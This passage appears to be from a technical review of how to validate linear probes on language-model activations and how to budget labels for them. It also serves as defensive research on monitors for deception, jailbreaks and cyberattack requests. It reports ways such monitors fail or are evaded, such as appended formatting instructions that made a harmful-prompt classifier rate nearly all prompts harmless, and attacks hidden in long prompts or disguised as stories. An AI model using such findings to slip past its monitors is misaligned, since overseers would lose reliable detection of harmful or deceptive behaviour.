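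A probe on the model's input embeddings is a stricter baseline, because embeddings also group similar words. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used both kinds of baseline for ten emotions, where guessing would be 10 per cent accurate. TF-IDF reached 54.6 per cent, the embedding probe 54.5 per cent, and a probe on layer 11 reached 63.6 per cent. Synonyms alone are therefore unlikely to explain the nine-point gain, but combinations of words that signal an emotion still could.

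The baseline also needs enough data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF's AUROC on toxic text rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled examples to 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe that beats TF-IDF on a few hundred examples may simply need fewer examples to learn the same word patterns.

An average score can hide failures on individual classes. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probed models for the kinds of steps they take in written reasoning. The probes beat text-only classifiers overall in all three models, but the text-only classifiers scored slightly higher on decomposition (splitting a problem into parts), which tends to be phrased in stock wording.

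A probe that does no better than a text-only classifier may still be detecting the property. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF on toxicity and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. On such data, even a perfect detector of harmful intent could score only a little higher than a classifier that looks for suspicious words. If the two tie, the dataset can't show whether the probe detects intent or vocabulary.

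### What do the activations add?

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead when the two contain different information. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common and 90 per cent of the words in a text have only one possible tag. The rest are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. A baseline that assigns each word its usual tag gets 95 per cent right. If the activations indicate the tag only for the ambiguous words, a probe on them gets 55 per cent right. That is 40 points below the baseline, although the activations contain the information needed to tag the words the baseline gets wrong.

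*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) solved this by giving both probes the baseline's information. One probe receives the baseline features B joined to the activations R, and the other receives B joined to a row of zeros. The difference between their scores is what the activations add. In the example, the probe with B and R gets everything right, so the activations add five points.

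Hewitt and colleagues also express the gain in bits:

gain = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R).

H(Y | B) is the lowest average number of bits per label that a probe of the chosen kind needs to predict the label Y from B, with bits counted as in Voita and Titov's codes. H(Y | B, R) is the same quantity when the probe also receives the activations R. In the example, the ambiguous words take one bit each to predict without the activations and zero bits with them. These words make up a tenth of the text, so the gain is 0.1 bits per word.

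With plain subtraction, RoBERTa appeared to lose information about parts of speech in its later layers. When Hewitt and colleagues applied the method with the input embeddings as the baseline, they found that the later layers had lost only information that the embeddings already contained. The method made no such difference for named entities or for whether a film review was positive.

To test for a cue, a researcher can include it in the baseline B. A gain close to zero means that the activations add nothing the probe can use beyond the cue. A clear gain means that they add something, which may be the property, another cue, or the same cue in a more usable form. For example, a linear probe on word counts can't capture how "not" reverses the meaning of "good", but the network may already have combined the two words.

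The data must also contain exceptions to the cue. If a yes-or-no cue agrees with a balanced label in a share q of the examples, the activations can add at most

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) bits.

This is 1 bit when q is 0.5, about 0.29 bits when q is 0.95, and 0 when the cue always agrees with the label. In that last case, the gain is zero even if the network represents the property perfectly.

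### Test items with misleading wording

A more direct check is to write test items whose wording suggests the wrong label. If the probe relies on that wording, its accuracy should fall.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used misleading requests to test probes for what a user's request requires. The probes predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Choo and colleagues trained them on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 ordinary ones and 220 misleading ones. One misleading request says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a need to look up current stock levels, but the answer is in the request.

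Each misleading item targets one of the three labels. On the targeted label, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 79 per cent accurate, compared with about 62 per cent for classifiers using word counts, word fragments or sentence embeddings. The table gives the accuracy for each label in per cent.

| Label | Probe, ordinary requests | Probe, misleading requests | Best text baseline, misleading requests |
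|---|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 97.3 | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| Needs processing | 97.3 | 67.1 | 55.7 |
| Changes something in the world | 99.2 | 97.3 | 79.5 |

The probes were less easily misled than the text baselines, but two of the three lost 25 to 30 points. The share of requests for which all three labels were right fell from 94.0 to 60.5 per cent. The probes' overall advantage over the baselines is large, but their advantage on outside information is uncertain. It is six requests out of 77, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two classifiers disagreed on no more than eight requests.

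The third probe had an easier test. A classifier that relied entirely on the misleading wording would get almost every request wrong, yet the best text baseline got 79.5 per cent right. Most of the requests were therefore not very misleading, so the probe's 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would perform against stronger cues.

The way Choo and colleagues made the items may also favour the probes. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled them without seeing the intended labels and checked them for ambiguity. Items whose wording misled Claude would probably have been rejected, so the remaining items may be ones that language models handle well.

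Accuracy can also drop for another reason, because misleading requests tend to be odd or difficult. Researchers could check for this by testing the probe on equally odd requests whose wording suggests the right label. If the probe did well on these but badly on the misleading ones, its errors would depend on which label the wording suggests, not on the oddness of the requests.

This check covers only the cues that someone thought to write items for. Choo and colleagues call their set a targeted stress test rather than an exhaustive measure. For example, the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 passed every cue test but failed on characters.

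### Taking out the words that give the answer away

To test whether a probe relies on particular words, a researcher can remove them from the texts and apply the same probe again. She can also train a new probe on the changed texts to test whether the activations still contain enough information to predict the label without those words.

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, did both for emotions. He took 80 texts that name or describe feelings openly ("I was devastated") and wrote 96 short scenes that avoid emotion words. In one, a table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photograph stands beside a small urn. Both sets cover eight emotions, including grief, rage and terror.

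Probes trained and tested on the open texts had an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models. When Keeman applied them to the scenes, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.94. New probes trained on the scenes reached 0.93 to 0.99, which is 0.011 to 0.066 lower than on the open texts. The new probes' scores alone would therefore understate how much the old probes depended on the style of the open texts. Both drops were larger in the smallest models.

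The two sets differ in more than emotion words, because Keeman wrote new texts instead of editing the old ones. The scenes also contain other words that hint at the emotion. Keeman checked them against fixed lists of emotion words, which would not include "urn", but a classifier trained on the scenes could learn that "urn" goes with grief. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, with only four scenes for each. If scenes about bereavement appear in both the training and test data, a probe can recognise the situation instead of the emotion. A better test would use kinds of situation that were left out of training entirely.

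Separate probes distinguished emotional scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of at least 0.999. To check that they weren't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested one on 24 detailed neutral stories, and it classified none as emotional. This is good evidence that the probe didn't rely on vividness, but it doesn't rule out other cues. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) has since expanded the keyword-free design to 480 items.

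Deleting words from training data can also repair a probe. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. A probe on the fourth layer of a small language model was 63 per cent accurate on balanced data, where gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies raised accuracy to 86.5 per cent. At the first layer, a probe trained without those words reached 93.7 per cent, about the same as one trained on balanced data.

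The repair worked because a few words carried most of the information about gender. Many cues aren't confined to a few words. For example, a dramatic story is still dramatic without its adjectives, and rewriting it as an ordinary request may change whether the model lies. If a new probe then fails, the researcher can't tell whether it failed because the cue is gone or because the property is.

### Looking at what feeds the probe

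All the checks so far require the researcher to suspect a cue, at least in general terms. Inspecting the computation behind a probe's score can reveal a cue that nobody expected. Researchers usually start by splitting the network's activity into sparse features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and interpret each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces such features to a probe's score in four steps:

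1. Train a linear probe, whose score is *w·a*.
2. Replace the main nonlinear part of each layer with a sparse model that approximates its output.
3. Follow the contributions of the sparse features forward to the score for a given text.
4. Find the features that best predict the score across many texts, and read the texts where they are most active.

For a toxicity probe on the language model Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The dataset's paired contexts were meant to separate toxicity from keywords, so a researcher who trusted its design would not have expected this.

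Whether relying on a cue is a fault depends on the probe's intended use. A probe that detects insults is suitable for finding insults, but it may miss a polite threat and flag a report that quotes an insult in order to condemn it.

The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active for positive and negative texts. It seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. Such a feature adds about the same amount to every score in the dataset, so it can't separate the two classes by itself. On other kinds of text that amount would be missing, and scores could shift relative to the threshold, a problem the held-out test set would not show.

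The truth probe also depended on features tied to its dataset. One feature responded strongly to city and country names, which is consistent with the dataset's many false statements about geography. Another responded to proper names and academic institutions, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* describes it as specific to the dataset.

Inspecting a classifier can suggest that it relies on a cue, which other checks can then confirm. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* reports preliminary work at Anthropic in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biology. A classifier that used sparse features gave one of them a large weight towards "harmless", though that feature responds to instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits. In three sets of artificially generated prompts, the feature was active in 10 to 15 per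 cent of examples, most of them harmless.

The sparse features led Bricken and colleagues to test formatting requests of this kind by adding them to 300 harmful prompts. The classifier then rated nearly all of the prompts harmless, and so did an ordinary probe on the activations. The probe had learned the same cue from the same data, although nobody could have seen this in its weights. Adding polite phrases, chosen by examining the ordinary probe's largest weights, had much less effect.

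Some researchers also remove the suspicious features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced SHIFT, in which a person judges which of the classifier's most influential features are irrelevant to the task and switches them off. Unlike earlier methods, SHIFT needs no examples in which the cue and the property disagree. This makes it attractive for detecting deception, where such examples are scarce.

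But the biographies are a weak demonstration of SHIFT's value. Switching off 55 features raised accuracy on balanced data from 63 to 88.5 per cent, but in the forum post, switching off only ten, all at the input embeddings, gave 85.6 per cent. Deleting the gendered words had worked about as well. The post argues only that a cue carried by individual words is too easy a test for SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

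Inspection also depends on how well the sparse features describe the network. They can merge two meanings, omit a cue or leave part of the activation unexplained. A person who reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly may see a pattern that doesn't hold for the rest. Finding nothing suspicious is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a cue and confirming it with new test items.

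### Changing activations along the probe's direction

Interventions test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a vector *v* to the activation and lets the network continue:

a′ = a + αv.

The outcome measured after the intervention has to be something other than the probe's own score. Adding α*v* to the activation *a* changes the score at that layer from *w·a* to *w·a* + α(*w·v*), so the score rises whenever *w·v* and α are positive, whatever the direction *v* represents. It will often rise at later layers too, because each layer mostly passes on its input.

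Raimondi and Gabbrielli steered a model towards the level of creating, and the level predicted by the probe rose by about 1 to 1.5 on average. They call this necessary but not sufficient for showing that the direction affects reasoning, because they had no reliable way to score the generated text automatically. When they intervened in deep layers, the text often broke down into repeated words, but the probe's predictions still rose.

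In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) measured how often a model gives in when a user insists on a false claim or presses it to share an opinion. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector derived from each kind of conversation. How often the model gave in during that kind of conversation varied by 22 percentage points for facts and 59 for opinions.

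But each vector also affected the behaviour associated with the other, by 11 points for facts and 19 for opinions, although the two were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity −0.11). Very different directions can therefore influence the same behaviour, so an effect doesn't identify what a direction represents. Baez and colleagues had matched the conversations for length, topic and several other features, but still expected subtle differences to remain. They suggest that spurious features of the data may explain the weaker and less regular effect on facts. That is possible, but a weak effect is not a reliable sign of a cue, because a cue can also have a strong effect.

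Suppose a probe is trained on lies told in dramatic stories and honest answers to ordinary requests. If adding its direction makes the model lie more often, the direction may represent dishonesty, or it may represent being in a story, where the model may lie more. To separate these explanations, the researcher can fit a story direction using only honest answers, half of them from stories, and steer along that too. If this increases lying by about as much, the first result is not evidence that the probe found a dishonesty direction. Marks and Tegmark made a comparison of this kind, and their direction for text probability had most of the effect of their truth direction.

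She can also remove the story direction from the probe's direction and repeat the experiment. If the effect remains, that would count against the story explanation, though the removal may be imperfect if she estimated the story direction from few examples. Deleting the probe's own direction would not show whether the probe relies on the story cue, because *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* showed that such deletion can damage other features the model uses.

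If steering has no effect, the probe may still detect the property, because the model's output on the texts tested may not depend on that property.

### Which errors does each check catch?

The table includes the control tasks and untrained networks from the work on grammar, and the transfer tests from the work on truth.

| Check | Error it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using only the text | Crediting the network with what simple wording predicts | Wording that the classifier can't learn from the available examples |
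| Probe on the input embeddings | Crediting later layers with what individual words predict | Cues in combinations of words |
| Conditional probing | Overlooking activations that add to a baseline but score lower alone | Cues left out of the baseline; the property, if the cue always matches the label |
| Control task with a random label for each word | Mistaking memorised words for a general property | Cues that many words share |
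| Untrained copy of the network | Crediting training with what random layers make readable | Cues that only a trained network makes readable |
| Transfer to another dataset | Reliance on a quirk of one dataset | Cues that both datasets share |
| Misleading test items | Reliance on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody wrote items for |
| Old probe on texts without the telling words | Reliance on those words | Other telling words and situations |
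| New probe on texts without the telling words | Assuming that the information disappears with the words | Cues that remain in the changed texts |
| Inspection of features | Reliance on a cue that nobody suspected | Cues that the features omit or merge with something else |
| Steering, compared with a direction for the cue | Taking the effect of a cue for the effect of the property | Cues for which nobody fitted a direction |

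## How should a small labelling budget be spent?

Most of these checks need labelled examples that the researcher then can't use for training. If she has only a few hundred labels, she must decide how to divide them between the two classes, between kinds of data, and between training and testing.

### A few positives and many negatives

When a behaviour is rare, a researcher may have three positive examples and thousands of negative ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra negatives help. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B activations to recognise spam emails, and on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct activations to recognise dishonest answers on MASK. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and others on the same positives with 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty.

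The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average score of the five best kinds of probe. Recall is the share of positives that a probe catches when its threshold allows false alarms on 1 per cent of negatives.

| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
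| Answers on MASK | 1 to 10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Answers on MASK | 50 to 150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1 to 10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50 to 150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A short calculation for the difference of means shows why the help is limited. Suppose the activations in each class have a variance of σ² along some direction. With P positives and N negatives, the variance of the estimated difference is

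σ² (1/P + 1/N).

This is 0.4σ² with five of each, and just over 0.2σ² with five positives and 1,750 negatives. Ten of each would give 0.2σ². For this kind of probe, an unlimited supply of negatives is therefore no better than doubling a balanced training set. Other probes may gain more, because they can also learn from the negatives how ordinary activations vary.

Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model could answer correctly. For spam, they asked Gemma whether each email was spam and dropped the ones it got wrong. For MASK, they kept questions that Llama had answered correctly before it was pressured to lie. This makes sense for honesty, since a model that gives a false answer out of ignorance isn't lying. But it makes the spam test easy, because Gemma can already classify every remaining email correctly when asked. The scores therefore don't show how well a probe would do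 on emails that Gemma misclassifies.

Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and that success on it doesn't guarantee success on complex misbehaviour. They also probed only one layer of each model. The text messages are another reason for caution, because the benefit of extra negatives mostly disappeared on a new source.

Extra negatives can also make a spurious cue stronger. If all three positives come from one programming task and the negatives come from everything else the model does, a probe can succeed by recognising the task. Negatives from the same programming task would be more useful than a larger number from elsewhere, and they need little labelling effort if the behaviour is so rare that nearly every unchecked transcript is a true negative.

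### Positives written by a language model

A language model can also write more positives when only a few are available. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten spam emails and asked for new ones that differed in structure. For the five best probes, adding one generated email for each real one worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real emails.

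Performance got worse when Tyagi and Heimersheim expanded the set to 10 or 20 times its original size, especially when they started with very few real emails. They suggest that the probes began to learn the style of the generating model, and they found some of the generated emails very similar when they read them. The effect varied by probe. Those built on sparse features kept improving even at 20 times the original size, while one based on class averages got much worse. The method has another weakness when the target is actual misbehaviour, because the only model able to produce realistic examples might be the one under suspicion, and the quality of those examples would be hard to check.

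Generated data can also fail when the model writes both classes. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), Llama-3.3-70B wrote conversations in which an assistant did or did not follow the user's instruction. When its prompt contained only a definition and an example, the probes' average AUROC on existing test sets fell from 0.778 with 80 training conversations to 0.712 with 590. When the prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the average rose from 0.803 to 0.879 over the same range. Across four generating models given the detailed prompt, probes trained on 590 conversations averaged 0.84, whereas training on 110 conversations from the same sources as the test sets gave 0.88. A small number of real examples can therefore train a better probe than several times as many generated ones, at least when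 the real examples come from the source where the researcher will use the probe.

### More examples or more datasets?

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the value of adding examples with that of adding datasets. They first trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA alone, using activations from LLaMA2-7b-chat. The probe was 82.3 per cent accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54.4 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50.

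They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds of task. Average accuracy rose to 69.2 per cent for logistic regression and 70.5 per cent for the difference of means, compared with 64.8 per cent for asking the model whether each answer was correct. Accuracy generally increased as they added tasks, but 10 examples per dataset (about 410 in total) did about as well as 800 per dataset (up to 32,800 in total).

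Liu and colleagues used more than 410 labels. They also used 100 validation examples from each of the 41 datasets, another 4,100 labels in total, to choose which parts of the network to probe. A researcher with only 410 labels would have to make this choice with much less evidence.

Many datasets can also share the same spurious cue. Many of the datasets originally contained only correct answers, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the false ones for nearly all of these. A probe could therefore learn to recognise text written by a GPT model, which would help on every dataset made this way. This may have raised the scores on the datasets for which GPT-4 wrote the false answers. It can't fully explain the results, because the difference of means was also 60 to 73 per cent accurate on three sentence-completion datasets that come with their own wrong endings.

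### When does variety pay?

Checkervarty studied how the need for variety depends on the property. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B and detected three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Each property had four to six test sets, each covering a different kind of conversation. For instruction-following, these included conversations in which the assistant refused a harmless question, contradicted a document the user supplied, or answered an earlier question again.

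Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations and fitted a curve to the scores:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)).

A(n) is the AUROC with n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The half-gain size m is the number of examples that gives half the improvement from L to U. If L is 0.5, U is 0.9, m is 20 and k is 1, the AUROC is 0.70 with 20 examples, 0.82 with 80 and 0.86 with 180. The half-gain size is useful for comparing properties, but a probe trained on m examples is still far from its best AUROC.

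The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. One possible reason is that each kind of instruction-following conversation is hard to learn. Another is that examples of one kind don't help with the others. The coverage test separates these explanations:

1. Pick one kind of conversation as the target.
2. Train probes of increasing size on that kind alone, on the whole mixed set, and on the mixed set without that kind.
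3. Test all of them on the target kind.
4. Divide the half-gain size of the whole set by that of the target kind alone. A ratio of 1 means that the kinds can replace one another. If they can't, the ratio is about equal to the number of kinds.

The table gives medians, first for generated conversations and then for real ones. The last column is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

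| Property | Half-gain size, one kind | Half-gain size, whole set | Ratio | AUROC on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Follows instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.80 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Follows instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.59 |

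Probes learned a single kind of conversation at about the same speed for all three properties. The large difference arose because examples of one kind of instruction-following barely helped with another. Training on the generated set without the target kind still gave 95 per cent of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only 67 per cent for instruction-following. A researcher probing for high stakes could therefore concentrate on one or two kinds, while one probing for instruction-following would need examples of every kind.

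Checkervarty also offers a rule for estimating the ratio R before testing on real data:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T),

where K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC on other kinds. With five kinds and T = 0.75, R is 3, so the mixed set needs about three times as many examples as a single kind. The rule was within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations and 8 of 13 with generated ones. That is good enough for deciding between 50 and 500 examples, but not between 100 and 150.

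The half-gain sizes leave out some of the labels these results depend on. Checkervarty used 290 to 1,908 separate real conversations per property to decide when to stop training the probes on generated data. For about a third of the curves, the confidence interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The medians are more reliable than any single value, but they cover only three properties.

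Probes could also transfer poorly between kinds because they learned cues. In one set of instruction-following conversations, every failure is a refusal in stock wording. Probes trained on real examples from this set scored near chance on all the other kinds, as a probe that had learned only the wording would. The coverage test measures whether one kind of data can replace another, but it can't distinguish a probe that learned a narrow version of the property from one that learned a cue. In either case, examples of other kinds might help where more refusals wouldn't.

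### Short training prompts and long prompts in use

Kinds of data can differ in form as well as subject. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for requests to help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and 99.1 per cent of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 10.0 and 87.9 per cent.

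Averaging explains the linear probe's failure. Suppose a harmful request takes up 1,000 tokens with an average score of +2, and the other 899,000 tokens in the prompt have an average score of −1. The overall average is −0.997, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe may respond correctly to the harmful tokens, but they are too few to change the average much.

Training the attention probe on long prompts as well reduced its misses to 1.3 per cent, at 22 times the training cost. Kramár and colleagues got close to this without long training prompts by changing how the probe combines its token scores. Their preferred probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3.0 per cent. One probe that instead used only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but raised false alarms on 82 per cent of harmless long prompts.

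This suggests spending part of a small budget on long conversations for the test set, even if the training set has none. A few dozen would have been enough to expose a miss rate of 99 per cent. The solution may then be a different formula rather than more labels.

### Can a better probe replace better data?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse features would help probes cope with poor data. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets and created four kinds of difficulty:

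- **Scarcity:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalance:** between 5 and 95 per cent positives.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Distribution shift:** eight tests with changed inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

With scarce labels or imbalanced classes, the experiments simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding probes on sparse features to the list of methods gave no meaningful improvement on average, although these probes had the best validation score on up to 40 of the datasets. With noisy labels or shifted inputs, the experiments compared a probe on sparse features directly with ordinary logistic regression, which did better on average.

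Researchers compared the methods directly when labels were wrong or the distribution had shifted, because validation data can't be trusted to pick the best method in those two cases. The method that scores highest may be the one that best fits the labelling errors or the old distribution's cues. A researcher who expects a shift therefore gains more from a few validation examples from the new distribution than from trying ten more methods on the old one.

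Sparse features did allow some repairs. For three of the shifted tasks, a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. For the third, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the probe needed all eight.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

The most direct study of these questions for image networks is *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, by de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025). They trained five kinds of probe on eight networks to detect properties such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. For properties relevant to a network's own task, accuracy began to level off at around 200 training examples. With 250, it averaged 97.3 per cent of the highest accuracy they measured. Probes for irrelevant properties needed more examples and were still less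 accurate.

The figure of 97.3 per cent would be slightly lower if measured from the 50 per cent that guessing gives. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images. The accuracy of a probe that uses a spurious cue can level off just as early, so the curve shows when more of the same data stops helping but doesn't show whether the probe has learned the property.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also found no measurable harm in training a probe on images that the network itself had been trained on. They could test this only for traffic signs and artificial pictures of trains. If the result holds more widely, researchers with little data can reuse labelled training images instead of collecting new ones.

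To study wrong labels, they flipped 20 per cent of the training labels at random, which reduced accuracy by a relative 9.3 per cent on average. Using the original labels of the bird photographs, 18.2 per cent of which were wrong, reduced it by 13.1 per cent. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average over all the networks and the second is for birds alone. Still, the real errors were far from random, since 93.4 per cent of them marked a feature as present when it was absent.

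Random errors do limited damage because they largely cancel out. If a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, the expected difference of means shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true length but keeps its direction. When most of the uncertainty comes from variation between examples, n noisy labels are worth about

n(1 − 2e)²

correct ones. With 20 per cent errors, 200 labels are worth 72. If three people judged each example and the majority decided, the same 200 judgements would cover only 67 examples. The error rate would fall to 10.4 per cent, but the 67 labels would be worth only 42 correct ones. For training, it is therefore better to label more examples once than fewer examples three times.

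The opposite can hold for the test set, because wrong labels lower even a perfect probe's score, as the parser's errors did for tense. Majority votes won't remove errors that come from a habit the annotators share, such as marking a yellow belly whenever the breast is yellow. The probe will learn the habit and score higher for it, because the test labels contain the same errors.

### Five ways to keep cues out

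Building a dataset takes more than labelling. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a dataset for even one concept may take substantial human effort, and that researchers can probe only for concepts they have defined precisely enough to label. Five common designs reduce the influence of spurious cues, but each has drawbacks and leaves some cues in place.

If a probe's direction is the average difference within minimal pairs, anything the two activations in a pair share cancels out. Pairs also save labels. If the activations in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is (1 − ρ) times that of an unpaired design of the same size. At ρ = 0.8, 20 pairs are as precise as 100 positives and 100 negatives chosen separately.

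Matched pairs require someone to write or find a close counterpart for every example, and for behaviour such as deception there may be none. A probe can also still rely on any cue that the edit always changes. In most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies, a harmful and a harmless reply follow the same user message, so a probe that recognises only the topic scores at chance. But in one set many of the harmless replies are refusals in stock wording, which a probe could recognise instead.

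Pairs that look minimal can also differ in more than the target concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses a language template to make examples with and without a concept such as ambition. In one pair, the positive sentence is about an athlete's gruelling training and the negative one is about the size of the crowd at his games. The two have the same grammatical structure, but a probe could tell them apart by topic.

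**Matching on length and topic.** When close counterparts aren't available, a researcher can select examples so that both classes have the same mix of lengths and topics. Suppose she has 100 dishonest answers, 70 of them long, and 100 honest ones, 30 of them long. She can keep 30 long and 30 short answers from each class, discarding 80 of the 200 labelled examples. She would lose more if she also matched on topic. The classes can still differ in ways she did not measure, such as tone. Broad categories also leave some of the original cue, because the long dishonest answers may still be longer than the long honest ones.

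**Crossing a known cue with the label.** Matching fails if some combination of cue and label is missing, for example if there are no lies outside dramatic stories. The researcher then has to collect the missing combination, so that lies and honest answers are equally common in both settings, and this can take many judgements. In an invented example, half of the answers in stories are lies, but only one in 20 answers to ordinary requests is. Finding 25 lies in each setting then takes about 50 judgements in stories and 500 in ordinary requests. The researcher could use only five lies from ordinary requests and give each more weight, but the probe would then depend heavily on those five.

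Each added yes-or-no cue doubles the number of combinations. Crossing three such cues with the label gives 16 combinations, so a budget of 200 examples allows about 12 for each. Crossing also leaves every unlisted cue in place. Devbunova crossed layout with purpose, for instance, but the label could still be predicted from the source of the text.

Kramár and colleagues filled in one missing combination by adding harmless requests that resemble attacks to the training data, such as one to explain how hackers broke into a company in 2017, so that cybersecurity vocabulary no longer always indicated an attack. Even so, the linear probe raised false alarms on 11.4 per cent of new requests of this kind, compared with 1.05 per cent of ordinary prompts. They used the opposite combination, attacks disguised as part of a story, only for testing, and the same probe missed 47.6 per cent of them.

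Taking examples from several independent sources reduces the influence of any quirk that the other sources don't share. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a direction can depend heavily on the choice of photographs. Each new source takes time to find and format, and the labelling rules may need adapting. Every source should supply both classes. If all the positives come from three sources and all the negatives from three others, the source predicts the label perfectly.

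The cues that remain are the ones all the sources share. For example, if GPT-4 wrote the false answers in 40 datasets, those datasets are not independent sources with respect to GPT-4's style.

**A test set from an unused source.** This design can show that the probe depended on a cue, though it leaves the cue in the training data. Liu and colleagues' probe seemed to work, scoring 82.3 per cent, but its score fell to 54.4 per cent on other datasets. The researcher can't train on the new labels, or use them to choose a layer, without losing the independent test. The test also won't reveal a cue that is present in the new source too, and a single new source gives little evidence of how much the score would vary across others.

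The researcher can use fewer labels by rotating the sources. She trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each has been left out once, so every label is used for both training and testing. But if she uses the results to choose the layer or the kind of probe, she still needs a final test on a source she didn't use to make that choice.

### A plan for 200 labels

Suppose a researcher wants to detect when a chatbot's answer contradicts a document that the user supplied. People can check for this by reading, which isn't true of deception. She has a budget of 200 judgements, and about a quarter of the chatbot's answers contain a contradiction (the figures in this example are invented). She could divide the judgements as follows.

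**100 for training.** She takes five sources, such as product manuals, news reports, medical leaflets, court rulings and recipes, and picks five documents from each. For every document she does the following:

1. Make a copy with one fact changed, so that a warranty lasts three years instead of two.
2. Ask the chatbot the same question about both versions, and keep the two correct answers.
3. Combine each version with each answer. This gives two examples in which the answer agrees with the document and two in which it contradicts it.
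4. Check all four.

Each document and each answer now appears equally often in both classes. Let s(D) be the score that a classifier gives to a document and s(A) the score it gives to an answer. If it just adds the two, the total for the agreeing examples is

s(D₁) + s(A₁) + s(D₂) + s(A₂),

and the total for the contradicting examples is the same. Such a classifier can't rank the four examples better than chance, so length, topic and tone are useless as separate cues.

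Two cues remain. An agreeing answer may repeat words from the document, such as "two years", while a contradicting one doesn't. In two of the five documents from each source, she can write "24 months" and "36 months" in the document and keep "two years" and "three years" in the answers, so that repetition no longer reveals the label. The other cue, how probable the chatbot finds an answer, is harder to remove. The chatbot wrote every contradicting answer for a different version of the document, so it probably assigns these answers low probability, which the probe may detect.

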